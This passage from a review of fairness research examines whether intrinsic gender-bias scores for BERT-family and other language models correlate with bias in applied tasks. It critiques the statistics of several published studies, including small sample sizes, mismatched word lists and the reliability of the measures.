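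4. They compared the passage scores with the network's probability that a female pronoun refers to neither name.

The rank correlation was 0.207 (p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹). Squaring 0.207 gives 0.043, so the template scores account for only about 4% of the variation in ranks, although Kurita and colleagues describe the two measures as highly correlated.

Another possible explanation is that some passages on male-dominated subjects name two men and use "she" for a woman mentioned earlier, in which case "neither" would be correct. Comparing the network's errors instead of its probabilities would have helped to rule this out, as would a matching test of male pronouns in passages on female-typed subjects.

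### Comparisons across models

A developer choosing between models also needs to know whether the model with the lower template score will be less biased in use. Delobelle and colleagues tested this on five models: two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and multilingual BERT. One task was to predict people's professions from their biographies. The bias measure was the difference between the share of men and the share of women whose profession the model identified correctly.

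Across the five models, the correlation with this gap was 0.47 for the log probability bias score and −0.80 for Tan and Celis's vector test. Delobelle and colleagues expect negative correlations because a higher biography score means more bias. This is puzzling because a larger effect size in the vector test normally means more bias too. Unless a sign is reversed somewhere, the models with stronger stereotypes in their vectors had smaller gaps.

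Five models are too few to settle the question. A correlation across five points has to be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.47 runs from −0.70 to 0.96, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or nearly perfect. The models also aren't independent, since DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT. Delobelle and colleagues fairly report finding no tangible evidence of a link between intrinsic and applied bias, but they didn't show that there is no link. They recommend testing the application as well as the model.

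*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) is often cited as evidence that template scores don't predict applied bias, but it used WEAT to measure bias in static word2vec and fastText vectors, and didn't test templates or masked language models. Its strength is the number of data points, because the researchers deliberately made the vectors more or less biased and trained hundreds of programs on them. In co-reference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with applied bias for word2vec, but none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with one measure of applied bias was positive or negative depending on how the researchers had altered the vectors.

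Some of these weak results may come from comparing measures of different biases. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) point out that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used word lists about careers and school subjects to predict bias about professions. When Katô and Miyao repeated the comparison on static vectors with word lists taken from the applied tests, they found moderate to high correlations with some measures of applied bias, but little or no correlation with others.

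Two studies from 2022 tested masked models. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 models, among them versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, but also GPT-2 and other models that predict the next word. One of their intrinsic measures was Kurita and colleagues' probability score. Another was Guo and Caliskan's association test on Reddit comments. These are the correlations for gender:

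| Applied measure | Probability score | Association test |
|---|---|---|
| detecting toxic comments | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| detecting hate speech | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| toxicity of generated text | −0.28 | 0.21 |
| sentiment of generated text | 0.54 | −0.03 |

The probability score does best at predicting how positive or negative the generated text is. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because generating text also uses the model's probabilities. But they could include only 12 of the models in the tests of generated text, so even 0.54 is uncertain. Both intrinsic measures used pleasant and unpleasant words, not professions, so the table doesn't show whether a stereotype about nurses would affect software that handles job applications.

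Matching the words to the task again made a difference for text generation. When Cao and colleagues ran the association test with toxic words, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. For detecting toxic comments, the correlation was still only 0.04.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, found weak correlations between intrinsic bias scores and bias in applied tasks. They tested only masked models, applying three methods of reducing bias, such as further training on gender-swapped sentences, to each of seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The intrinsic scores came from sentence pairs like those in CrowS-Pairs, not from templates. The applied tasks were classifying biographies, judging how similar two sentences are, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

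A likely reason, Kaneko and colleagues found, is that the altered models gradually relearned social biases during training for each task, both from the texts and from the labels people had given them. A template score taken before this training can't detect a bias that the model learns during it. Developers who use template scores as a check should at least repeat the test on the finished model, though Kaneko and colleagues found only weak correlations there as well.

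A strong correlation can also be misleading. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several applied measures when all of them were calculated on the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure was calculated on WinoBias instead, the correlation almost vanished (r² = 0.025). The original correlation may partly have reflected the shared dataset. But WinoBias contains different sentences, so this could be another case of comparing two different biases.

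Unstable scores would weaken these correlations even if the underlying relationship were strong. A standard formula in statistics gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the correlation a measure would have with a repeat of itself. If the template score and the applied measure each have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 between them will appear as 0.48. Weak correlations are therefore a good reason not to rely on current template scores when choosing a model, but weaker evidence that stereotypes in a model have no effect on its later use.

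None of these comparisons includes ModernBERT or other recent encoders. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews the older studies and also concludes that an intrinsic score can change while behaviour in an application does not. Sellam and colleagues' 25 BERT runs would allow a more precise test than five unrelated models, because a correlation of about 0.40 would be statistically significant. That test would cover only differences caused by the random seed, so it would also need a second set of models trained on different text.
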